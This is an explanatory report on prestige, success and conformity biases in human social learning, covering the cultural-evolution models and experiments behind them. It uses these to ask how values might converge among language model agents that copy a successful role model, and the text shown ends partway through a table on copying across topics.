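# Prestige-biased learning in humans as a model of value convergence among language model agents

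## What do prestige bias, success bias and conformity mean, and what can a language model agent copy?

Prestige-biased learning is the tendency of people to copy those whom others admire and willingly defer to. It is one of several forms of selective copying that researchers in cultural evolution study. They use formal models and experiments to find out when selective copying makes the members of a group alike, as part of their work on cultural transmission, the passing of behaviour, beliefs or values between individuals through learning rather than genes. Researchers have recently applied the idea to artificial intelligence. In *How do Role Models Shape Collective Morality?*, Liao, Tang and colleagues (2026) simulated a society of large language model agents, showed them a successful role model, and used theories of human social learning to explain why the agents moved towards its values.

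If agents copy the most successful agent, will they come to share its values, and does research on people give us reason to expect this? These questions are hard to answer partly because someone who copies the best hunter in a village may be following any of several cues, and different cues lead to different predictions about the village. Another difficulty is that a software agent can store a copied value in more than one place, and some of those places are very easy to wipe.

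### Whom to copy, and on what cue

A girl in a small village who wants to learn to hunt with a bow can copy the hunter who brings home the most meat. This is success bias, or payoff bias, a tendency to copy individuals or behaviours that visibly earn more. The size of the catch can be a misleading cue, though. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019) note in their review, *Prestige-biased social learning*, that a hunter's returns depend on more than skill where large game is widely scattered and conditions fluctuate. A month of watching may not be enough to tell her who is good.

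She can look instead at the other learners. Suppose most of the young people gather round one hunter, listen when he talks and help him cut his canoe. If she copies him for that reason, she shows prestige bias, a tendency to copy individuals to whom others freely give attention and deference, whether or not their success can be observed. Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012) caution that this technical term differs from the everyday meaning of prestige, an acknowledged difference in status. For example, a chief's son may outrank everyone in the village even if no learner pays attention to how he shoots.

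*Formalising prestige bias* (Nakata, Masumi and Toya, 2024) sorts earlier definitions of prestige into two groups. Some define prestige by first-order cues, which belong to the admired person, such as a job title, a style of dress, a confident manner or generosity. Others define it by second-order cues, meaning how other people behave towards that person, such as watching or imitating them. The distinction matters when designing an experiment, because a learner might respond to one kind of cue but not the other. Writing "a famous hunter" into a description supplies a first-order cue, while showing the crowd around the hunter supplies a second-order one.

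Conformist transmission means adopting the majority's variant with a probability greater than its share of the group. A learner who copied someone at random would adopt it with a probability equal to that share. Egozi and Ram (2024), in *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics*, illustrate conformity with grips on a table tennis paddle. If 60 per cent of the players use a grip and 80 per cent of the newcomers adopt it, the newcomers are conforming. If only 40 per cent adopt it, they are avoiding the majority.

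The girl may instead copy a cousin of her own age and build, reasonably guessing that what works for the cousin will work for her. This is similarity bias, the tendency to copy those who resemble the learner, for example in age, sex, group or outlook. Finally, she may ignore the people and pick the barbed arrowhead because it looks deadlier. This is content bias, in which something about the behaviour or idea itself makes it attractive, regardless of who holds it.

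In a real village, success, prestige and popularity tend to go together. The best hunter is often admired, and once enough people have copied the way he fletches his arrows, his method is also the majority's. An observer who sees the whole village start fletching with three feathers therefore cannot tell which bias caused the change. To find out, a researcher has to separate the cues, for instance in an experiment where the admired hunter is a poor shot.

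### Henrich and Gil-White's theory of prestige

*The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) explains why people defer to a skilled hunter who has no power to make them. Henrich and Gil-White call their explanation an "information goods" theory because the admired person offers knowledge. Most later work builds on it.

The theory of prestige bias holds that hunting takes many skills that a beginner could not work out in a lifetime of trial and error, so natural selection favoured learners who could rank the people around them and copy the most successful. (The literature calls the copied person a "model"; this report uses "exemplar" to avoid confusion with language models.) But copying a complicated skill well requires long, close contact, and a good hunter has limited time. Learners therefore compete for access to him and offer deference in return. *The Big Man Mechanism* (Henrich,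 Chudek and Boyd, 2015) lists some forms of this deference: helping with the exemplar's projects, praising him in public, giving him gifts and giving way to him in conversation.

Once many learners defer to skilled people in this way, a newcomer who cannot yet tell a good shot from a lucky one can still see who has the most followers. Henrich and Gil-White, as quoted by Egozi and Ram, describe the size and lavishness of this clientele as a "convenient and reliable proxy" for the quality of what a person knows. On this account, prestige bias means using other learners' deference to choose whom to learn from. It should matter most when skill is hard to judge directly.

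The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people benefit from deferring to an expert. Jiménez and Mesoudi point out that if many people defer to the same expert, each has only a small chance of being taught anything, so deferring may bring them very little benefit.

The theory separates prestige from dominance, an older kind of rank that humans share with many other social animals. People defer to a dominant person out of fear and avoid him when they can, but they defer to a prestigious person, and stay near him, because they want something from him that is hard to obtain by threat. Henrich and colleagues cite research on university sports teams in which prestige and dominance rankings were uncorrelated and teammates sought advice on many topics from the prestigious players. In *Dominance in humans*, Zeng, Cheng and Henrich argue that institutional authority tends to elicit dominance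 and that onlookers can mistake some signs of dominance for prestige. Labeling someone "the leader" in an experiment therefore does not specify which kind of rank is meant.

The difference matters a lot for the spread of values, because followers have a reason to learn from a leader they admire and not just comply, as they would with one they fear. When Henrich and colleagues modelled followers who deferred to a leader without learning from them, the leader's example produced little cooperation. Status differences produced cooperation in large groups only when followers learned from the leader.

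The theory also implies that prestige can become a poor guide to skill. A newcomer who chooses which fisher to copy by the size of the crowd around them, rather than by their catch, adds to that crowd and makes it a slightly stronger signal for the next newcomer. Nakata and colleagues simulated the extreme case, in which an agent's prestige was only the number of times others had already chosen it. All the agents began equal and none had any skill, yet almost all of them ended up copying the same individual.

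Field evidence that prestige outlasts its usefulness is more mixed. Jiménez and Mesoudi review a 2008 study by von Rueden and colleagues of the Tsimane in the Bolivian Amazon. It found that good hunters were still respected after hunting had begun to lose its importance in the village, but they had no extra influence when the community met to settle disputes. Influence was associated with formal education and fluency in Spanish.

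Prestige can also extend to matters where the exemplar has no special knowledge. Henrich and colleagues explain this with a learner like the girl in the village. The best hunter leaves early in the morning, eats a lot of carrots, says a short prayer before he shoots, puts charcoal on his face and adds a third feather to his arrows. Any of these habits might explain his success, and she can't find out which, so she copies most or all of them. Copying useless habits is wasteful, but missing the one that matters would be worse. The same reasoning could lead her to copy his opinions on sharing or marriage, which makes the theory tempting as an explanation of how values spread.

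Jiménez and Mesoudi point out that Henrich and Gil-White are inconsistent, describing prestige as specific to a domain in one place and as extending beyond it in another. They also offer an alternative explanation for wide influence. Perseverance or general intelligence can make the same person good at many things, and it is then sensible to follow that person's lead in other fields. Because copying people outside their field sometimes brings in useless or harmful habits, Jiménez and Mesoudi expect influence to be strongest in the field where the person earned it.

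### What a language model agent is

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Its output depends on its weights and its context. The weights are numbers that training sets and ordinary use doesn't change. The context is the text the model reads before it answers, including instructions, any memory that the surrounding software supplies, and messages from other agents. Even when nothing in the context pushes a model one way or another, it leans towards some answers and values, and this leaning is its model prior. For example, a model that recommends sharing to anyone who asks will probably also recommend it in a simulated village, whether or not there is a role model to copy.

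A language model agent runs such a model in a loop, where it reads a situation, acts and reads the result. Suppose the girl in the village is an agent. Ordinary software writes out her situation: she is a young hunter, food is short, and yesterday a man called Aru brought in three deer and gave half the meat away. The model reads this and writes an action, perhaps to go hunting with Aru. The software works out what happens next and adds it to the text. At the end of the day, it may prompt the model to reflect on events and save the reply, such as "people who share do well here", in a file. The next morning, the software searches the file for notes relevant to the new situation and adds them to the context before the model answers.

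The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes this cycle as a write-manage-read loop and treats such memory as what turns a "stateless text generator" into an adaptive agent. "Stateless" means that the model's answers don't reflect earlier interactions unless the software puts a record of them back into the context.

### Three places to store a copied value

If the agent now starts to favour sharing, the change could be in the current context, in saved text, or in the weights. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) divides the memory of language models in the same way, into working memory in the context window, external memory stored outside the network, and parametric memory in the network's parameters. A value that exists only in the current context disappears when that context ends, but one that the software has saved to a file can return in later rounds if the search finds it. Only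 a change to the weights would alter how the model responds when its context contains no earlier text.

The difference is easy to see in the notation of *NextMem* (2026), slightly simplified here. An agent with a textual memory responds to a situation *s* with

LLM(θ; *p*, *s*, *c*)

where θ stands for the weights, *p* for the instructions and *c* for whatever text the software has fetched from memory. Copying a role model changes *c* and leaves θ alone. An agent with parametric memory responds with

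LLM(θ⁰ + Δθ; *p*, *s*)

where θ⁰ is the original set of weights and Δθ is the change that experience has made to it. There is no *c* in the formula, because what the agent has learned no longer needs to appear in the text. Some systems, NextMem among them, save compressed numerical codes in place of readable notes. For present purposes these belong with saved text, since the underlying weights again stay as they were.

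Designers have practical reasons to store experience as text rather than in the weights. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026), which concerns agents that hold long conversations with one user, reports that weight updates often work for only one model, are hard to revise, and risk catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what the model could do before. A text file is easy to inspect, correct and delete, whereas a hunter can't easily erase what he learned growing up.

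Saved text can still carry a good deal of social influence. *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling* (Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which agents shop in a marketplace, go about their day and then meet on first dates, where they can see what the other is wearing. In an illustrative example, an agent's date wears an Armani blazer. The encounter enters the agent's written memory, and its preferences shift towards an Armani suit. When the researchers removed the social meetings, agents bought status goods at a significantly lower rate. The effect also appeared with luxury goods the researchers had invented, so the model's prior knowledge of famous brands cannot fully explain it.

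### Four things that "convergence" can mean

A report that a group of agents converged may have any of four easily confused meanings: the agents came to behave alike, state the same values, agree with one another, or agree with the exemplar.

People can behave the same way while holding different values. Suppose two villagers both give away half their meat, one because she thinks it right and the other because he fears gossip. An observer who counts portions will see no difference between them until the gossip stops. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports a related result from repeated games on networks, where each player can gain by letting the others cooperate. Groups of agents could match the level of cooperation in human groups even though the decisions of individual agents did not match those of individual people.

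Followers' agreement with one another can also change independently of their agreement with the exemplar. In the role model simulation, each agent has a social value orientation (SVO) score, its ratings of cooperation and sharing minus its ratings of exploitation and robbery, which runs from −4 to +4. Suppose the exemplar scores +4 and three followers score −2, 0 and +2. If all three followers move to 0, they agree perfectly, but their average distance from the exemplar is still four points. If each instead rises by two points, to 0, +2 and +4, their average distance from the exemplar halves, but they remain as far apart from one another as before.

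Value convergence, in the strict sense, means that the differences between agents' measured values shrink over time, whether or not the agents end up with the role model's values. Only the followers who all ended at 0 converged in this sense, and on average they moved no closer to the role model.

The conclusion then depends on the measure used. Ratings like those behind the SVO score are quick to collect after every round, but an agent's rating is also text that the model generates from its context. A note in memory that praises sharing may therefore raise the rating without changing how the agent acts.

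Other researchers borrow questionnaires and value scales made for people. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of simulated communities that run mainly on GPT-4o, uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include benevolence and achievement. It sets an agent's values with a line in its prompt such as "You prioritize Benevolence". An agent may not adopt the values in its prompt, however. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave agents value profiles from the World Values Survey, an international survey of public attitudes, and had them discuss 15 topics over repeated conversations, updating a written memory after each. In nearly half of the cases, the agents failed to show their assigned profile within the first two conversations. The paper therefore separates instantiation, whether an agent takes on a value, from retention, whether it keeps it. Studies of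 convergence need this distinction because agents that never held their different assigned values will look as though they have grown alike.

The remaining approach is to observe what agents choose. Cross and colleagues counted purchases. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) examines play in a sequential social dilemma, a game in which private gain and common benefit conflict over many moves. Social value orientation there has its usual meaning in psychology, the weight a person gives to others' outcomes relative to their own, and differs from the SVO score above. A choice that requires the agent to give something up is better evidence than a rating, but it still does not distinguish an agent that values sharing from one whose notes record that sharing increases its payoff. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the game so that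 sharing lowers the agent's payoff and see which agents keep sharing.

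## What does the theory predict about when copying makes a group agree, and on what?

The formal models of cultural evolution simplify by assuming that each person holds one of two variants, such as fletching arrows with three feathers or with two, rather than a value score with many levels. The modeller tracks the share of the group that holds each variant. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson set out the basic equations in their 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*. Modellers can use these equations to work out when a group will agree, how fast, and whether it will settle on the variant that works best or on whichever one its early members happened to hold.

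### Copying the majority and copying what pays

Let *p* be the share of the village that uses three feathers and *p′* the share after one round of copying. If all learners copied someone at random, *p′* would equal *p*, give or take chance. Conformist learners change the share according to

p′ = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where *D* is the strength of conformity, from 0 to 1. The factor 2*p* − 1 is negative when fewer than half the villagers hold the variant and positive when more than half do, so conformity shrinks minorities and enlarges majorities. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest in an evenly split village and falls to zero when everyone agrees, because there is then no other variant to copy.

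In *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, Henrich and Boyd (1998) use a version in which each learner observes three people. When *D* is 1, the learner always takes the variant that at least two of the three hold, and a share of 60 per cent rises to 64.8 per cent in one round. When *D* is 0.4, the same share rises only to 61.9 per cent. If conformity acts alone, everyone in the village eventually holds the variant that was more common at the start, whatever its merits.

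Success bias has a similar equation:

p′ = p + p(1 − p) B(π₁ − π₂)

Here π₁ is the average payoff of people who use three feathers, π₂ is the average payoff of people who use two, and *B* measures how strongly learners respond to the difference. Henrich (2001) explains in *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations* that in each round a learner meets one person they might copy, and switches if that person is doing better and has a different variant. While three feathers are rare, few learners meet anyone who uses them, so the variant spreads slowly. Its spread speeds up as the village approaches an even split and slows again when few people are left to convert, which produces an S-shaped curve.

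The equation only works if learners can see what others earn. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) cites experimental evidence that imitation accounts for about 62 per cent of people's strategic choices. But it also cites experiments in which people often responded to what others did rather than to what they earned. That would make *B* small in many real settings.

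A learner may well do both, and then the two forces add up:

p′ = p + p(1 − p)[B(π₁ − π₂) + D(2p − 1)]

Suppose three feathers are better, *B* times the payoff difference is 0.2, and *D* is 0.4. The bracket is zero when *p* is 0.25, so the better variant spreads only if more than a quarter of the village already uses it. At 20 per cent, the bracket is 0.2 − 0.24 = −0.04. Multiplying by 0.2 × 0.8 gives a change of −0.0064, so the share falls to about 19.4 per cent in one round. If the share starts at 30 per cent, it rises to 30.8 per cent in the first round. It passes one half after ten rounds and reaches 98 per cent eight rounds later.

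In general the threshold is ½ − B(π₁ − π₂)/2D. If B(π₁ − π₂) is larger than *D*, there is no threshold and even a very rare variant spreads. Henrich compares the threshold with the point at which programmes can stop paying people to adopt an innovation because it will spread unaided, often thought to be 20 to 30 per cent of potential adopters. He also cites Iowa farmers, who took nine years to reach 20 per cent adoption of hybrid corn and only six more to reach 99 per cent. Both patterns fit a small amount of conformity, but a modeller can choose *B* and *D* to put the threshold anywhere below one half, so the fit is fairly weak evidence of conformity.

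The payoff difference can also be negative, as it may be for sharing. If generous hunters end up with less meat than stingy ones, success bias spreads stinginess. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, show that conformity alone could maintain a norm of cooperation that lowers people's payoffs only if it had more than half the weight in learners' choices, and then no new practice could ever spread. Conformity can maintain punishment with much less weight. When nearly everyone cooperates, villagers who punish cheats seldom have to do it, so they end up only slightly worse off than villagers who don't punish. If people fail to cooperate by mistake one time in fifty, and punishing someone lowers your payoff half as much as being punished does, a conformist weight of about 0.01 is enough to keep punishment common. If the penalty is heavy enough, people then do better by cooperating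 than by cheating.

Whether success bias makes a group kinder or more selfish depends on which values high earners tend to hold in the situation the learners see, so the theory alone doesn't predict either outcome.

### One exemplar that everyone watches

In the equations above, learners meet one another at random. The role model simulation is closer to a village in which everyone watches the same hunter. If a fraction *c* of the people who do not yet share his variant copy him in each round, and nobody else held it to begin with, the share after *t* rounds is

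1 − (1 − c)ᵗ

With *c* at one fifth, 20 per cent hold the exemplar's variant after one round, 36 per cent after two and about 89 per cent after ten. The formula has no threshold and doesn't include the variant's payoff. So once people have decided to copy the hunter, his useless habits spread as fast as his useful ones, as long as learners copy both.

This case also shows why the choice of convergence measure matters. If the village began unanimous, the followers at first become less alike, because some have switched and others have not. After three rounds the village is almost evenly divided, so two followers picked at random disagree about half the time. After ten rounds they still disagree about 19 per cent of the time. A researcher who stopped after three rounds would find a large movement towards the exemplar but no value convergence. If the followers had begun with a wide mix of values,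 agreement with the exemplar and agreement among followers might both rise from the first round.

When a crowd copies one famous exemplar, the adoption curve is steepest at the start and then flattens. Henrich shows that people who work out the better variant alone, from evidence about its payoff, produce a curve of the same shape. Because such curves are rare in studies of innovation, he argues that people mostly learn from each other. But the shape alone can't distinguish independent learning from copying one exemplar, so a researcher needs a comparison group that never sees the exemplar. The formula also assumes that nobody drops a variant after copying it, which is doubtful for an agent whose memory can be wiped.

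### How unrelated values spread along with useful ones

The girl who copies the best hunter's prayer along with his feathers copies his habits together instead of choosing among them. In Henrich's modern example, fans of the basketball player Michael Jordan do the same when they buy the cologne he uses or shave their heads like him.

How far a useless trait spreads depends on how strongly it correlates with success in the population. Suppose a village has 20 successful hunters and 80 others. If 15 of the successful hunters and 40 of the others pray before shooting, prayer is more common among the people whom learners prefer to copy, so it will spread. If only 10 of the successful hunters pray, half of each group prays, and copying the successful hunters leaves the share of people who pray unchanged on average.

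McElreath, Boyd and Richerson (2003), in *Shared Norms and the Evolution of Ethnic Markers*, give a mathematical model in which a style of dress does not itself affect anyone's success. When people copy the successful, the share of people who wear that style changes roughly in proportion to its covariance with a behaviour that increases success, meaning the degree to which the two occur together. This covariance shrinks when learners copy their dress from one person and their behaviour from another, which McElreath and colleagues call recombination.

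Irrelevant values should therefore spread unusually easily when there is only one exemplar. Everything he believes is associated with success, because he is the only successful person anyone sees. If the villagers watched five successful hunters who disagreed about sharing, they would have much less reason to adopt any one hunter's view. An experimenter could test this by keeping the exemplars equally successful and varying their values. Whether people actually copy values this way, or only skills, is a separate empirical question.

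Critics of these models object that people do not copy ideas exactly. They hear a few sentences, infer what the speaker meant, and tend to reconstruct something close to what they find natural to believe. Henrich and Boyd (2002) reply in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture* that cultural evolution does not require exact copying. If people tend towards several natural positions, selective copying can still determine how many end up at each. The reply is less helpful when there is only one such position, because everyone would move towards it whoever they copied. An observer could easily mistake that convergence for the influence of an exemplar.

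### Prestige that grows with each new follower

So far the exemplar's appeal has stayed fixed. Egozi and Ram let it grow with the crowd by having learners choose one after another. The chance that the next learner chooses a particular hunter is proportional to

α × (his apparent success) + (1 − α) × (the number who have already chosen him)

where α is the weight on success, between 0 and 1. When α is 1, learners ignore the crowd. As it approaches 0, they care about little else.

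Egozi and Ram prove that, if all learners use the same weight and judge success alike, this process is equivalent to a Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The proportion of red eventually settles, but it is as likely to settle near 90 per cent as near 50. Two equally good hunters are in the same position if their learners give equal weight to success and to the crowd. One hunter may end up with nearly all the followers because of how the first learners happened to choose.

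On average, hunters attract followers in proportion to their apparent success. Crowd-following doesn't change that average, but it makes the outcome in any one village much more variable. Egozi and Ram express this with an effective population size, the size of a population without crowd-following in which chance would matter as much. It is roughly the actual population times α, the weight people give to success. In a village of 1,000 people with an α of 0.1, chance matters about as much as it would in a village of 100 without crowd-following.

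Suppose one person in 1,000 discovers a variant that makes its holders about 4 per cent more attractive to copy. Under their formula, the variant has about an 8.4 per cent chance of eventually taking over the whole population if learners look only at success, about 0.9 per cent if the weight on success is 0.1, and about 0.16 per cent if it is 0.01. A variant with no advantage would have a 0.1 per cent chance. The group also agrees sooner when learners follow the crowd. The theory therefore predicts that prestige feedback produces fast agreement, but that the winning variant depends a lot on chance. A harmful variant can spread if a heavily copied person happens to hold it.

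Following the crowd can still be sensible. Egozi and Ram also simulated learners who each used the weight that minimised their error. Later learners relied more on the crowd, and their average error fell to about 0.05, compared with more than 0.7 when everyone used the same fixed weight. But the simulation calculated the best weight using the ideal value of the trait, which a real learner would not know.

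Nakata and colleagues add that agreement based on prestige may not last. They simulated two populations in which agents could hold either of two traits and occasionally switched at random. In one, agents gained prestige only by being chosen as someone to copy. In the other, ten of the 100 agents had permanently high prestige. When random switches were rare, both populations usually settled on one trait. When switches were common, the population with ten permanently prestigious agents never settled, while the other still did but often reversed abruptly. Under the strongest prestige bias they tried, more than 80 per cent of the population could change trait in a single step, because one heavily copied agent switched at random and nearly everyone followed. Nakata and colleagues attribute the difference between the populations mainly to how unequally prestige was distributed.

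The quality of direct evidence may determine whether prestige runs away like this. Skinner (2019), in *First-order transition in a model of prestige bias*, studies a different kind of feedback, in which examiners admit the highest-rated candidates to a prestigious class and then judge them more favourably because they belong to it. Over many rounds, the examiners can come to rely more and more on the candidate's class. The strength of this bias jumps when the precision of the examination crosses a critical level. If the same holds for learners choosing whom to copy, a small change in how clearly they can see who is successful could greatly change how much they follow the crowd.

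### Why copying may not leave a group better off

A group that copies its successful members does not necessarily do better than one that doesn't. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, showed this with a simple model of an imaginary animal, the snerdwump. Its environment has two possible states, each suited to a different behaviour. Some snerdwumps find out for themselves which behaviour is right, at some loss of fitness. Others copy a random member of the previous generation, without that loss.

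In Rogers's example, the right behaviour earns 2 and the wrong one earns 0. Individual learners find out which is right, but doing so takes 0.9 off their earnings, leaving an average of 1.1 per generation. Each generation, there is an 80 per cent chance that the environment is disturbed, after which either behaviour is equally likely to be right. A lone copier among individual learners gets nearly up-to-date information and earns 1.2 on average. If everyone copied, nobody would be checking the environment, so the information would go out of date and the average would fall to 1.0. Copiers therefore spread as long as they earn more than individual learners, which is until they make up about 56 per cent of the population. Everyone then averages 1.1, the same as in a population with no copying.

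Rogers's copiers choose at random whom to copy, but he argues that the result also holds when they favour some individuals over others. It requires that the benefit of learning alone stays constant, while the benefit of copying is higher than that when copying is rare and falls below it as copying becomes common. *Critical Social Learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) describes a strategy that can avoid this result. A critical social learner copies first, then tries to find a better behaviour if the copied one works badly. This saves effort and still lets the population respond to change, so the average benefit can rise. Agreement reached by copying is thus poor evidence that the group has found something good, unless its members also test what they copy.

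### Why some groups stay different

Copying can make each village uniform without making all villages the same. Suppose two villages disagree about the proper bride price. In each generation, one learner in twenty in each village takes their belief from the other village, and the rest copy a neighbour at random. The gap between the villages' averages then shrinks by a tenth each generation and has more than halved after seven. This example comes from Henrich and Boyd (1998), who put the loss at 5 per cent, which would be right if only one village took in outside beliefs. Yet neighbouring peoples often stay different for many generations despite trade and marriage.

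Conformity is one explanation for why groups in contact keep different beliefs. If *D* is 0.4, two villages that start with opposite majorities and mix at the same rate can settle with about 87 per cent of each holding its own belief, because conformity removes the foreign belief as fast as contact brings it in. Henrich and Boyd discuss three rival explanations: the groups may live in different environments, each may have settled on its own workable solution, or each may punish people who break its norms. They reject the first as a general account, citing the Nuer of southern Sudan, who occupied Dinka land for over a century without becoming Dinka. Since there are rival explanations, similarity within a group does not show that its members copied one another.

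Similarity bias can also help preserve differences. If learners ignore nine out of ten outside influences because outsiders don't resemble them, the gap between the villages shrinks by about 1 per cent a generation instead of 10. But unless learners ignore outsiders completely, the difference will last only if some other force renews it.

McElreath and colleagues show how that could happen. In their model, people do better when they meet someone who follows the same norm, as when two drivers keep to the same side of the road. They can't see a stranger's norms, but they can recognize dress or dialect, and they prefer to deal with people whose dress or dialect matches their own. They also copy successful people. In one run, a norm started at 55 per cent in one population and 45 per cent in the other, and the same style of dress was in the majority in both. In each population, people who followed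 the more common norm did better, so others copied them and that norm spread. Eventually each population had its own norm and its own style of dress to mark it.

The preference in this model concerns whom people deal with, not whom they copy, so the model supports similarity-biased copying only indirectly. One norm takes over everywhere if migration is too high or if the same norm is common in both populations at the start. If people often learn dress and norms from different sources, the populations' norms may stay different, but dress stops being a reliable guide to them.

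### Six predictions

The models make these predictions about a group of learners, human or artificial:

1. When learners can see what others earn, the higher-earning variant spreads, and it spreads faster the larger the difference. If the exemplar's variant visibly earns less, they move away from it. This assumes that learners compare payoffs and respond to them more than to a title or a reputation.

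2. A group that watches one successful exemplar moves towards it fastest at the start, and adopts values that had nothing to do with its success as well as those that did. The assumptions are that everyone sees the same exemplar, copies its traits as a bundle and keeps what they have copied.

3. A rare variant dies out below a threshold share even though it pays better, but spreads once it is above the threshold. For this to happen, learners must favour majorities, conformity must outweigh the payoff difference while the variant is rare, and learners must observe a fair sample of the group.

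4. When learners can see how many followers each exemplar has, groups reach agreement sooner, but separate groups that begin alike often settle on different variants. This requires learners who choose in turn and give the crowd more weight than visible success, and exemplars who start out roughly equal.

5. Groups whose members prefer to copy people like themselves become uniform inside while remaining different from each other, until heavy mixing or a shared exemplar brings them together. The groups must start out different and have visible markers, and either conformity or a reward for fitting in must renew the difference.

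6. In a changing environment, more copying does not raise the group's average payoff, and a group of copiers keeps an outdated variant longer than a group of individual learners. This assumes that copying is cheaper than finding out for oneself and that copiers do not test what they copy.

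## Whom do people copy when success, prestige, numbers and similarity disagree?

The equations take people's preferences among cues as given. Experimenters mostly measure these preferences with small tasks that have a right answer, such as designing an arrowhead, choosing a crop or picking the longer of two lines. A participant can work out the answer alone or look at other people's answers. The experimenter decides whether the participant learns those people's scores, how many others follow them, or what they have in common with her.

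### High scorers and majorities

In *An experimental comparison of human social learning strategies* (Mesoudi, 2011), players designed arrowheads for a virtual hunt. Several quite different designs worked well, so a player who improved her own design step by step could get stuck with a mediocre one. She could also copy the highest scorer, copy the most common design, average several designs or copy someone at random. When players copied, they nearly always copied the highest scorer, even in the first rounds. Those who did this more often earned more. But most players relied mainly on trial and error, and the gains from copying came largely from a minority who copied the highest scorer on more than half of their turns.

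A farming game shows more exactly how people combine scores with numbers. In McElreath, Bell and colleagues (2008), *Beyond existence and aiming outside the laboratory*, 163 students at the University of California, Davis, played in groups of four to seven. In each of 60 rounds, a student planted wheat or potatoes. Yields varied randomly, averaging 13 units for one crop and 10 for the other, and the better crop could change every 15 rounds. Students could move the mouse over boxes on the screen to see what their group members had planted in the previous round and how much it had yielded.

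McElreath and colleagues fitted five models of learning to about 7,900 of these choices. In the model that fits best, a student gives about two thirds of the weight to her own experience and one third to what she sees others do. Within the social third, the share that goes to the majority is

2 / (1 + exp(δd²))

where *d* is the difference between the average yields she has seen for the two crops, and δ is a constant that they estimated at 3.2. If the yields are equal, the share is 1 and she looks only at which crop is more common. It falls to about 0.62 when the yields differ by half a unit and to 0.08 when they differ by a whole unit. The rest goes to the crop with the higher average yield. As the true difference was three units, the majority usually had little influence.

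When the students did turn to the majority, they favoured it slightly more than in proportion to its size. If two of three neighbours had planted wheat, the part of the choice based on the majority favoured wheat with a probability of about 79 per cent instead of 67.

Because the students made so many choices, the statistical evidence for this model over the alternatives is overwhelming, but the model explains only slightly more of their behavior. On a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 100, it scores about 40, while a model in which students fall back on their own experience instead of the majority scores 37. The game therefore gives strong evidence that students looked at yields first, and that the majority had a real but small effect on what they planted.

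People also respond to how successful someone is, not only to who is best. *The evolutionary basis of human social learning* (Morgan, Rendell and colleagues, 2011) reports four experiments with 255 people, nearly all of them students at St Andrews. In part of the last experiment, players had to judge whether a tone was rising or falling in pitch. They could pay to hear the tone, or copy one other player's answer after seeing that player's rank and their own. They copied higher-ranked players more often, and players who were doing badly responded most strongly to a high rank. Good and bad players were equally unlikely to copy someone near the bottom. The ranks were worth following, because high-ranked players also did better when they answered alone.

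### Prestige when scores are hidden

Players in these games could see how well others were doing. Henrich and Gil-White's theory concerns the harder case in which learners cannot see this and have to judge people by the attention they attract. Chudek and colleagues tested this in 2012 with Canadian children aged three and four. The children saw two adults, one whom bystanders watched and one whom they ignored, and were more likely to adopt the preferences of the adult the bystanders had watched. A second study, with more children, found that children were no more likely to copy pointless actions from a high-prestige adult than from a low-prestige one.

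Even the positive result may not show a bias for learning from prestigious people in particular. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023) argues that the apparent prestige bias in animals and in children up to about age five could come from much older psychological processes. A child who looks where others look will see more of what the watched adult does, and that alone might lead her to copy it.

Evidence from adults fitted the theory no better. In *Adult learners in a novel environment use prestige-biased social learning* (2012), Atkisson, O'Brien and Mesoudi had adults design an artefact on a computer and told them how long other participants had supposedly spent looking at each member of their group. Participants used these viewing times to choose whom to copy, as the theory predicts. But they used them just as often when they could see actual scores, which should make prestige redundant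 according to the theory. The viewing times were fictional, so they carried no information about skill. Jiménez and Mesoudi note in their 2019 review that scores appeared only in the last set of trials, by which time participants may have grown used to choosing by viewing time. When they wrote, there were few direct tests of prestige bias, and the results were mixed.

*The emergence and adaptive use of prestige in an online social learning task* (Brand, Heap and colleagues, 2020) reports a cleaner test, in which prestige arose from the players' own behavior instead of being made up by the experimenters. The researchers recruited 269 people online to take a 100-question quiz in groups of up to ten. Each question had two possible answers and covered geography, art history, languages or the weights of objects. Players could answer a question themselves or press "Ask Someone Else" to copy another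 player's answer. A player's prestige was the number of times others had copied them during the first 40 questions.

In two thirds of the groups, players who asked for help during those 40 questions saw the others' scores, and they copied the highest scorer about 94 per cent of the time. Being copied often was therefore a sign of doing well. For the last 60 questions, players in half of these groups could choose to see either how often each player had been copied or a random identity number, and they chose the copying record an estimated 96 per cent of the time. Players in the other half could choose between the copying record and the scores, and they chose the copying record only about 3 per cent of the time. So people used prestige when it was the best guide available, but rarely when they could see who was succeeding.

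The remaining groups saw only identity numbers during the first 40 questions, so their early copying was arbitrary and the record of who had been copied was uninformative. Brand and colleagues expected these groups to show no preference for the copying record, and report no strong evidence of one. Their estimate, converted to a percentage, is that players chose it about 83 per cent of the time, but the margin of error just includes 50 per cent, which would mean no preference. The result leaves open the possibility that people favour popular players even when the popularity has no basis, which would be enough to start the runaway prestige that Egozi and Ram, and Nakata and colleagues, modelled.

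How much people rely on prestige depends on whether they can see who is successful and on what that information costs. In a pilot study in Finland, players guessed a hidden pattern on a grid. They used prestige least when they could see scores for free. When they had to pay to see scores, they used prestige as much as when it was the only information they had.

### Prestige outside the expert's own field

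A player who is good at geography may know nothing about art. Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021), in *Trusting the experts*, repeated the quiz with 397 people to find out whether learners take this into account. During the first 60 questions, players who asked for help saw the others' scores on the current topic. During the last 40 they chose between two kinds of information about the others, and different groups faced different pairs:

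| Choice offered | Share choosing the first |
|---|---|
| Times copied on this topic, or on a different topic | 95% |
| Times copied on this topic, or on all topics | 94% |
| Times copied on all topics, or on a different topic | 92% |
| Times copied on a different topic, or a random number | 89% |

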